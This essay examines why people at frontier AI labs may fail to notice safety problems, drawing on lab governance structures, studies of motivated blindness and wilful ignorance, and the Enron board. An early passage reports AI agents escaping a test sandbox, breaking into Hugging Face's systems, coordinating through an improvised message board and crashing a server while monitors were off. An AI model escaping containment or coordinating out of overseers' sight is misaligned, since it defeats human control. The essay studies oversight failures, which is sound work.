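# Why boards and employees of frontier AI labs might fail to notice safety problems

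## Who at an AI lab is supposed to notice safety problems

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The labs are open about the dangers of their products. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But outsiders are rarely the first to learn whether a particular model is dangerous, because the test results, monitoring logs and worried conversations are inside the company. The public therefore relies on people at the labs to notice problems early, and most of those people grow richer if the company grows.

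People with a stake in a company often overlook signs that it is doing harm. Sometimes they notice the signs but keep quiet or carry on anyway. These failures look similar from outside but need different remedies. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of who at a lab can see what, who is responsible for responding, and what each person stands to gain.

### What a warning sign looks like

A warning sign is information available inside or around a company that a competent, disinterested person would want someone to investigate. It does not have to prove that anything is wrong.

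In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Critics from two advocacy groups, publishing as Not For Private Gain (2026), pieced together the preceding weeks. As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents on separate tasks leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour might have raised an alert, but it was not running on these tests.

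Test results and broken rules can also be warning signs. OpenAI decides when a model is safe to release under its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework names a "critical" level of dangerous capability, and OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for that level before any model reached it. In August, the company's preliminary finding was that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. By September, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had given Astra that designation but still had not updated the framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. But a disinterested person would still want to know why OpenAI hadn't followed its rule, however good the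 improvised protections were.

### What employees, directors and investors can see

Employees see the most because they run the tests, read the logs and answer the alerts. Specialists bear part of the duty to notice problems. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also had a Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks, but dissolved it in August 2026 and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Everyone else has a looser duty to escalate, which means passing a warning up to someone with the authority to act on it.

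Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, so an employee's wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Founders are the extreme case. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, in the week of the company's stock market debut. At that price, each founder's holding is worth about $21 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with roughly $4 billion in shares. Ordinary staff own far less, though their equity may be a larger part of their wealth.

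Directors work part-time and outside the company's daily operations. They see what managers show them and what they think to ask for. But a board can replace the chief executive. Independent directors, who are not executives and have no material business or family tie to the company, are there because they have less to lose by hearing bad news.

Investors see the least of the technical work and gain most directly from growth. A large early backer may get a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, reports that before the company's listing, holders of its preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Someone who buys shares on the stock market relies on the prospectus, the quarterly accounts and the news. Some investors also gain in more than one way. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing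 equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, Zinner reported. Investors are supposed to ask hard questions before they invest, but afterwards most can do little except sell their shares, which does not make a model safer.

### OpenAI: a foundation, a company and a committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds the models. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation alone appoints those directors, and it can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to clear this structure in October 2025, also required that on safety and security questions the directors consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not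 shareholders' financial interests.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific duty to notice safety problems. This board committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about AI safety decisions, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The committee has used its powers at least twice, to formally request delays.

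The committee's position is strong on paper, but it learns of problems largely from the people it oversees. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, the company said its leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures.

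In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest, who joined in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers that the company profiles on its website. The board is independent in the narrow sense that only one director, the chief executive Sam Altman, is an OpenAI manager. Not For Private Gain argues that it is not independent in a broader sense, since most directors either run companies that are significant customers or have other interests in the sector. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which pays for its charitable work. No director personally receives that money, but the Foundation, which can halt a release, has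 more to give away if the company does well.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second director with no vote on the company's board, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and put him on the safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so at least one member of the committee joined it expecting problems.

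### Anthropic: a trust and a single founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it divides control among classes of shares. Lichtenberg describes five classes, three of which matter here. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and lasts until that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The founders fill the remaining seats through their Class F share. Amazon and Google hold stock with almost no votes. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

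So investors cannot easily force Anthropic to put profit first, but they would also struggle to make it take a safety problem seriously if the founders and the trust had both missed it.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustees are independent of management and investors and advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Their share gives them a say over who sits on the board, but not over which models the company releases. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A fifth seat had been empty since August, when its holder left to become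 an Anthropic executive.

The board's own safety and risk committee is closer to the work. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules excuse Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of American reporting, explains that the nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated board seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. The trustees are independent of the share price, but the decision on that seat can therefore pass to employees whose wealth depends on that price.

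Other labs are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. The parent company's directors have legal authority over the lab, and they must divide their attention between AI safety, advertising and the company's other businesses. A delayed model costs such a company a smaller share of its income than it would cost a standalone lab, which ought to make its directors more willing to hear bad news. But no body like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust chooses those directors.

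### Five steps from problem to remedy

For a safety problem to end in a remedy, five things have to happen:

1. The problem leaves a sign, such as a test result or a log entry.
2. Someone notices the sign and sees that it matters.
3. That person reports it.
4. The report reaches someone with the authority to act.
5. That person acts.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps in this chain succeeds 80% of the time when all the steps before it have succeeded. Only about 33% of problems (0.8⁵) would then end in action, even though nobody in the chain is doing badly. Making one step perfect would raise that share only to 41%. If one step's success rate fell to 20%, perhaps because staff are afraid to report problems, the share would drop to 8%.

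A second channel could be an outside inspector who runs separate tests and can take the results to a regulator with power to intervene. If this channel fails as often as the first, but independently of it, both fail for 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, of problems, so about 55% end in action. If the second channel fails whenever the first does, the figure stays at 33%. Most real arrangements fall in between. For example, an inspector who has to work from the lab's own test results and report to its chief executive shares the first and last steps with the staff, and the figure is about 49%.

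It matters that managers brief OpenAI's safety committee. If the committee hears only what staff have noticed and managers have passed on, it can improve the last step of that process, but it isn't an independent way of noticing problems. Equity can also reduce independence, because two groups that both own shares in the company may miss the same things even if they look separate on an organisation chart.

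### Five ways the chain can break

| Explanation | What happens | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Someone who knows of the problem hides it | Noticing, or reaching a person with authority |
| Lack of information | Nobody ran the test, or those who saw the result lacked the knowledge to read it | The sign's existence, or noticing |
| Motivated blindness | Someone has the sign in view and fails to register it, because registering it would be costly | Noticing, and again when the report reaches a person with authority |
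| Silence | Someone notices and does not pass it on | Reporting |
| Knowing acceptance of risk | A person with authority understands the warning and goes ahead | Acting |

Motivated blindness is the least familiar of these. Ethics Unwrapped's *Motivated Blindness*, a University of Texas teaching page that draws on the business scholars Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, defines it as an often unconscious tendency to miss other people's wrongdoing when noticing it would run against one's own interest. One of its examples is an executive who overlooks sexual harassment by a star employee but would have noticed and punished the same conduct in an average one. At a lab, the same tendency can also lead people to miss a dangerous property of a model that everyone built in good faith.

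A related problem is wilful ignorance, which means choosing not to obtain information that one could easily have and might then have to act on. A manager who never orders a test because they suspect it will turn out badly has broken the chain at the first step. To an outsider, this looks the same as an innocent lack of information.

A safeguard against one cause of failure can be useless against another. Legal protection for employees who speak up helps when they see a problem but stay silent, not when they sincerely see no problem. More testing can supply missing information, but it will not stop a chief executive who has read the results and decided to release the model anyway. That requires someone with the power to overrule the decision.

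Real events, such as those at OpenAI over the summer, are hard to sort into these categories. The team that saw the message board in May might not have known enough to understand it, or might have had reasons not to look harder. The staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue might have knowingly accepted a risk or badly underestimated it. The monitoring software might have been off through oversight or by choice. The published timeline is consistent with each of these explanations and contains little about what the people involved believed at the time.

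## Experiments on why people overlook what it pays them not to see

Researchers can learn more about what people believe from a laboratory experiment than from a published timeline. They give everyone the same evidence, randomly assign who gains from which conclusion, and pay people for accurate answers. If the groups still disagree by more than chance would explain, their assigned roles must be the cause.

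### One case file, two sides

In the early 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues began running experiments based on a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had. They also knew that a judge had ruled on the same file, but not that the award was $30,560. Each student guessed the award, then the pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's figure applied.

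The students had little money at stake. In a 1995 version described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 to them, and a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned another dollar. Still, nobody gained by guessing dishonestly, and two groups with the same file should have guessed about the same on average. Instead, the plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments were almost twice as high as the defendants', according to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

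In the 1995 experiment, some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Those who knew before reading settled less often. This suggests that people go wrong mainly while they are reading, because they give more weight to the facts that help their side.

That result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found a substantially smaller drop in settlements. Their Bayesian analysis of the old and new data together favoured the view that the timing makes no difference. They still called the replication a success, partly because the students' lopsided weighting of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop they found. A stricter reader could conclude that timing has little or no effect on settlements.

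There is more evidence for the more basic finding that people predict in favour of their own side. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested it on 391 students at two leading American law schools, with no money involved. He randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. Afterwards they anonymously predicted which side would win. About 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had sat as judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Most of the students had learned their role less than an hour earlier, and the gap between the two sides was in the same direction in all six semesters of the study.

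A 30-point gap is large, but as Spamann points out, it is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. In a company, one unbiased person may be enough to raise an alarm. If each member of a five-person team independently had a 30% chance of being swayed, all five would be swayed only about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). But colleagues at an AI lab talk to each other and have the same employer, deadline and share price, so they will tend to be swayed together. The true figure must therefore be higher, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

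### What people believe in private

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports two experiments that tested whether negotiators and advocates believe their slanted claims or are only pretending to. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. All read the same information about a company that was up for sale. The agents first gave their clients a valuation, which they had reason to slant. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation and were told to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

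The private figures were slanted too. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who had knowingly exaggerated in public would have had good reason to drop the exaggeration in private, so most agents probably believed the private figures they wrote.

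The agents also underestimated their own bias. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the second, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. People knew in general that their role might affect them, but this did not help them correct for it.

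More surprisingly, the type of pay had no detectable effect on the agents' private valuations in the first experiment. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and others whatever future business the client chose to give them. Those on the flat fee slanted their valuations even though they had nothing to gain from it. With only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that taking away a safety researcher's shares would make them impartial if they still worked for the people who want to release the model. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can recognise that they did something for money, but that the influence of a relationship is harder to spot.

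They also had 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. This modest difference came from a line of text about an imaginary employer. The participants were also on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

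In all these studies, everyone saw the evidence but disagreed about what it meant. This resembles the situation of a safety team deciding whether an odd test result matters, but is less like that of a director who never learns about the test.

### Choosing not to look

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied wilful ignorance in 2007 with a simple game, which Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, describe in a review of the research that followed. One player chooses between two options, A and B. The player knows that A pays them $6 and B pays them $5. What the other person gets depends on which of two versions of the game they are in:

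| | Version 1: interests conflict | Version 2: interests coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Player $6, other person $1 | Player $6, other person $5 |
| Option B | Player $5, other person $5 | Player $5, other person $1 |

The player can click a button, for free, to find out which version it is. Anyone who cares about the other person should click, because in version 1 giving up a dollar earns the other person four, while in version 2 the selfish choice is also better for the other person. But 44% of players chose without clicking. They could take the $6 and tell themselves that it had probably done no harm.

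Willful ignorance is one of the best-replicated findings in the area. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, stayed ignorant. In some experiments, people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. But the share varied from 16% to 73%, and a few studies, including some with Norwegian participants, found no sign that people use ignorance as an excuse.

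*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Its main result, as quoted in Earth Notes' online *General Bibliography*, was that 40% of participants avoided the information and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points, so not knowing seems to change the decision for about one person in six. That drop is a better measure of harm than the 40%, because many of those who don't look would presumably have taken the $6 anyway, and Grossman and Hua note that others may not have been paying attention.

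Small changes to the game greatly affect how many players stay ignorant. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, far fewer did so when they had to choose whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when the game showed the payoffs unless they declined. Time pressure increased ignorance. In *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, Vu recommends making the ethical option the default and moralising less, since people whose self-image is threatened have a reason to avoid the information.

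The lesson about defaults seems the most useful in this literature for an AI lab. If directors must ask for each dangerous-capability result, they can stay ignorant by doing nothing, whereas they would have to make an effort to ignore results that arrive automatically. But a player in the game knows exactly what the button will reveal and can understand it at a glance. A director may avoid a technical report because it is long and hard to read, and sending more reports won't fix that.

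### How small concessions add up

Wilful ignorance involves a choice at a particular moment. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) tried to explain a slower process they called "moral seduction", in which pressure builds up on professionals who think of themselves as honest, and mostly are. Their example is auditors, whose clients hire them, pay them and can dismiss them.

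They suggest how an auditor might come to help a client cover up violations over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would mean explaining the previous year's approval. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both covering up the violations. An audit professional quoted in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) described real cases in similar terms: "Companies don't start off saying we're going to commit accounting fraud".

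On this account, the same person moves from motivated blindness to concealment without making one big decision to be dishonest. An investigator who arrives years later will find a cover-up and may wrongly conclude that it was one from the start. Something similar could happen at a lab that makes one reasonable exception to a testing requirement. The lab then has a precedent for the next exception and a reason not to re-examine the first.

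Two mechanisms are thought to drive the process. One is that speaking up brings a sure loss now, such as a lost client or an angry manager, while keeping quiet brings only some chance of a larger loss later. People facing that kind of choice tend to risk the larger loss. The other, which Moore and Loewenstein emphasise, is that self-interest affects judgement quickly and without effort, whereas remembering one's professional duties takes thought. People require less evidence for what they want to believe than for what they don't, and busy people have less attention left to correct themselves. If so, a lab's staff would be most prone to overlooking problems just before a release, when they are busy and the tests matter most.

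Much of this is still theory. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present the four-year sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and they have evidence only for its separate parts. One part is that people accept someone else's self-serving proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. But in the 2010 experiment with auditors, it made no detectable difference whether they reviewed the company's accounting first or worked out their own answer first.

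### A scandal among the researchers

In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published some of the best-known experiments on gradual change. Participants checked other people's estimates, much as an auditor would. They were more likely to let inflated estimates pass when the inflation grew in small steps than when it came all at once, as the theory of moral seduction predicts.

Harvard, where Gino was by then a professor, later concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers published between 2012 and 2020, and it revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. The 2009 study is not one of the four papers, but that doesn't show that its data are sound. The claim that people miss gradual wrongdoing is plausible, but that study alone isn't enough reason to give it much weight here. Gino was not an author of the experiments on negotiators, company valuations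 or auditors described above, and the work on wilful ignorance comes from many separate groups.

Bazerman co-wrote one of the four papers, on whether people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, nine years after publication. His 2025 book, *Inside an Academic Scandal*, is about working with a colleague whose data turned out to be false. Although he is an authority on how people overlook misconduct, he did not notice it in his own paper. He may have had a motive not to look closely, as any co-author of a successful paper does. He may also have lacked the information, because academics routinely trust data that a colleague has collected. Expertise in AI safety may not protect people from overlooking problems either.

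### Experts with more at stake

No experiment has tested people who stood to lose a billion dollars, so the case for applying this research to AI labs rests on weaker studies of people doing their real jobs and on guesses about the effect of larger stakes.

Practising lawyers, like students, predict outcomes that favour their own side, according to a study that Spamann reviews. But lawyers have some choice over which cases they take, so some may have been optimistic about their cases before they were hired. *Let's Not Make a Deal*, by Kiser, Asher and McShane, compares settlement positions with eventual awards in 2,054 cases that went to arbitration or trial after both sides rejected a settlement. It finds frequent errors by plaintiffs and defendants alike. Experts with real money at stake therefore do make mistakes, but the study doesn't show how common those mistakes are, because lawyers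 who judged their cases accurately probably settled and so weren't in the sample.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side had to decide which nearby districts were comparable, and each tended to choose those that helped its case. Autor objects that the negotiators may have been making strategic statements they did not believe. Loewenstein and a team later asked doctors and financial planners about conflict-of-interest rules and found motivated bias in both groups, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

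So experts are not immune. Experience could still help if they regularly learned they had been wrong, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that litigators do, because a litigator would have to lose many trials before blaming their own judgment instead of unfair judges. People who forecast catastrophic risks from AI get even less of this feedback, since a model that causes no disaster might have been safe or might have avoided one by luck.

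Larger stakes could make people either more or less likely to overlook a problem. A founder with $21 billion in shares has more reason to believe that a model is safe, but also more reason to find out if it isn't, because a disaster would destroy the company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that in auditing the pressure to please will usually outweigh the threat of lawsuits, because the pressure is immediate and certain while lawsuits are remote. But a bad audit mostly hurts strangers, whereas if the worst fears about AI are right, the people who overlook a problem would be among its victims, along with their families. None of these experiments put the participants themselves in danger, so the results may overstate how likely AI developers are to overlook the most extreme risks. They seem a better guide to harms that would fall on other people, such as those from a model that helps criminals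 break into computers.

### Warnings, disclosure and accountability

Telling people about the bias does very little to reduce it. In one of the lawsuit experiments, Babcock and colleagues explained it to students before they negotiated, and neither the gap in their guesses nor the settlement rate changed. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded some of his law students, just before they made their predictions, that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. He found no good evidence that the reminder helped, though his sample was too small to rule out a real benefit.

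A more demanding exercise worked much better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the motorcycle case, and asked 23 of the pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own side before negotiating. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 in the pairs that wrote down weaknesses, compared with about $21,800 in the others.

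The students may have been following a hint about which way to change their predictions, because the instructions told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and told defendants the reverse. The experiment was also small and used students. Lawyers consider the other side's arguments all the time, and Spamann's students were still biased just after arguing the case against an opponent. Still, other researchers have reduced several kinds of misjudgment by making people argue against their own views, and the exercise takes very little effort. A lab could require every team that wants to release a model to write the best case for delaying the release.

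Disclosing a conflict of interest is a popular remedy, but it informs the audience without changing how the person with the conflict sees the evidence. Cain, in a doctoral dissertation supervised by Moore and Loewenstein, set out what he called disclosure's "many shortcomings". In 2000, American regulators made companies reveal how much they paid their auditors for non-audit services, but the Enron and WorldCom scandals still followed. People already know that lab employees own shares. This may make outsiders more sceptical of an assurance that a model is safe, but it won't help them work out whether the assurance is wrong.

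Accountability can improve or worsen people's judgment, depending on whom they answer to. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues review evidence that people who must justify themselves to someone with known views drift towards those views, often without realising it. If they have already made the decision, they look for reasons to defend it. A safety team that reports to an executive who is impatient to release a model is answering to someone whose views it knows. People think more self-critically when they answer to an expert whose respect they need and whose opinion they cannot guess. Even a cautious overseer's opinion can be easy to guess. Paul Christiano's worries about losing control of AI are public, so staff who brief him on OpenAI's safety committee may lean towards caution. That would offset the commercial pressure without necessarily making their judgment more accurate.

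The 2006 paper recommends putting such experts inside the firm, where they can challenge a decision quickly, and giving them legal protection. Arthur Andersen had such a group, but without legal protection, and the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron's accounts.

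## Enron: a board that was told and did not ask

Enron was an American energy company that traded contracts for gas and electricity. It was the seventh-largest company in the country when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001, and its directors seemed as surprised as anyone. Investigators later obtained the slides the directors saw, the minutes of their meetings and their auditors' private emails, so we can compare what the board was told with what it did. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which drew on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors.

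### How Enron hid its debts and losses

Enron's trading business depended on cheap credit, so the company wanted its accounts to show little debt and steady profits. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains that accounting rules let a company leave a separate entity's debts off its books if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept money at risk in it worth at least 3% of its assets. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, set up and ran partnerships called LJM1 and LJM2 that did business with Enron as if they were outsiders, so he was on both sides of the deals.

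Some of these deals were sales in name only. Enron would sell LJM an asset just before the end of a quarter, report the proceeds, and later buy the asset back. This had much the same effect as borrowing the money, but the accounts showed no loan. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it sold this way in late 1999.

Other deals, called the Raptors, hid losses. Suppose Enron owned $100 million of shares in a technology company, and their value fell to $60 million. If an outsider had agreed to cover the loss, an arrangement known as a hedge, the outsider would owe Enron $40 million and Enron could report no loss. Each Raptor was supposed to be that outsider. But LJM2 put $30 million into each one and took out about $40 million within six months, which left little in it except claims on Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Raptors could cover the losses on paper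 only while Enron's share price stayed high, and in 2001 it fell along with the investments. Powers and his colleagues believe that the sham hedges raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

### What the directors heard

Enron's directors looked qualified to catch this. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, had been an accounting professor and dean at Stanford's business school. Other directors included a chartered accountant and a former head of the federal agency that regulates futures trading.

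On 7 February 1999, partners from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the audit committee a one-page summary of four accounting issues. Each had at least one H beside it, for high risk. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, spoke from separate notes that the committee did not receive. They listed nine accounting practices, all rated high-risk, and he had written on them that many of the practices "push limits". A colleague's lawyer later confirmed that Duncan had told the committee this, but Jaedicke did not recall it. The lawyer was writing in May 2002, after prosecutors had indicted Andersen, when its partners had an obvious interest in showing that they had warned the board. But the committee did receive the one-page summary, and Andersen gave it similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. At the 1999 meeting, no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Directors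 of an AI lab would be in a similar position if they heard that a model was high-risk but that the safety team was comfortable with releasing it.

In June 1999, Fastow proposed LJM1. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from companies that did business with it, but the chairman, Kenneth Lay, could make exceptions. He made one for Fastow and asked the board to endorse it. The board agreed in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. It approved LJM2 that October and LJM3 a year later, though LJM3 never began operating. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the board had applied the code rather than waived it, but all three presentations to the board had included a request for a waiver.

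One expert condemned that decision before anyone knew the outcome. In May 1999, Benjamin Neuhausen, a member of Andersen's in-house group of accounting experts, emailed Duncan about Fastow's plan. He wrote "Conflicts galore" and asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan replied that he agreed, and that Andersen would insist on the board's approval before accepting the plan.

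The finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000. The slides listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. In a handwritten note, the corporate secretary wrote, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". A hedge is meant to transfer economic risk, so if the note is accurate, the committee heard about the Raptor's basic flaw. An Enron employee told Senate staff that they had overheard one director, Norman Blake, tell Fastow that Enron should get "a patent" on the design.

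At the same meeting, the committee heard that LJM2 had brought Enron more than $2 billion in cash flow in six months, and that Fastow spent three hours a week on it. Blake took special note of the $2 billion, but no one asked how so little work could produce so much money.

The board set up checks on LJM but carried them out badly. In February 2000, the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on a single sheet that listed eight LJM deals and described each in ten words or fewer. Its members never asked for the approval forms, which were usually only a few pages long.

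In October 2000, the finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from LJM. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's head of pay for figures on all the top executives' outside income. He avoided naming Fastow because he was afraid of starting gossip, and when no figures came he stopped asking. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow, who told them he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

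For a year, the directors could probably have learned this with a phone call. They might not have acted so fast in 2000, when Enron's share price was high and no reporters were asking questions. But because they did not ask, they did not have to decide whether to act.

### What managers and auditors kept from them

All 13 directors whom Senate staff interviewed denied that they had failed in their duties. They shared a lawyer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 13 separate opinions. Winokur argued that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix problems that others had concealed. The board's longest-serving member said asking more questions would not have saved Enron, because managers and auditors were not telling the truth.

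Much of this defence is accurate. The report by Powers and his colleagues has a chapter on the board, which the law professors Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, reprinted for their students. It describes several things that managers withheld:

- Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, secretly had a stake in Chewco, an earlier partnership that did business with Enron.
- The list of LJM deals for 1999 left out two of the ten, and the list for 2000 left out the buybacks.
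- Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a return of about 18%. In October he showed its investors a figure of 51%.
- Managers apparently never told the board about one of the four Raptors, or about a rescue of the Raptors in early 2001.

The directors also believed that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was approving every LJM deal. He later testified that he did not know he was supposed to.

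Enron's board had set up the Powers committee, and Winokur was one of its three members, so he left the other two to judge the board. They found that managers had denied the directors important information, but also that the directors had not understood the significance of the information they had. They called the checks on LJM a genuine effort, but thought the board should never have approved a conflict of interest that needed so many. The Senate investigators, who had subpoena powers that the Powers committee lacked, were harsher. They pointed out that the February 2001 list of deals mentioned "Raptors I, II, III, IV", although the directors said they knew of only three. The Powers committee thought the finance committee could reasonably have taken the last two for copies of the first. That seems fair, but it doesn't excuse approving the first Raptor.

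Andersen's partners had more doubts than they shared. In 1999 and 2000, they privately put Enron in their "maximum" risk category. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and earnings they described as "intelligent gambling", and decided to keep the client. Jaedicke testified that he offered the auditors time alone with his committee at every meeting, and that they usually said they were comfortable.

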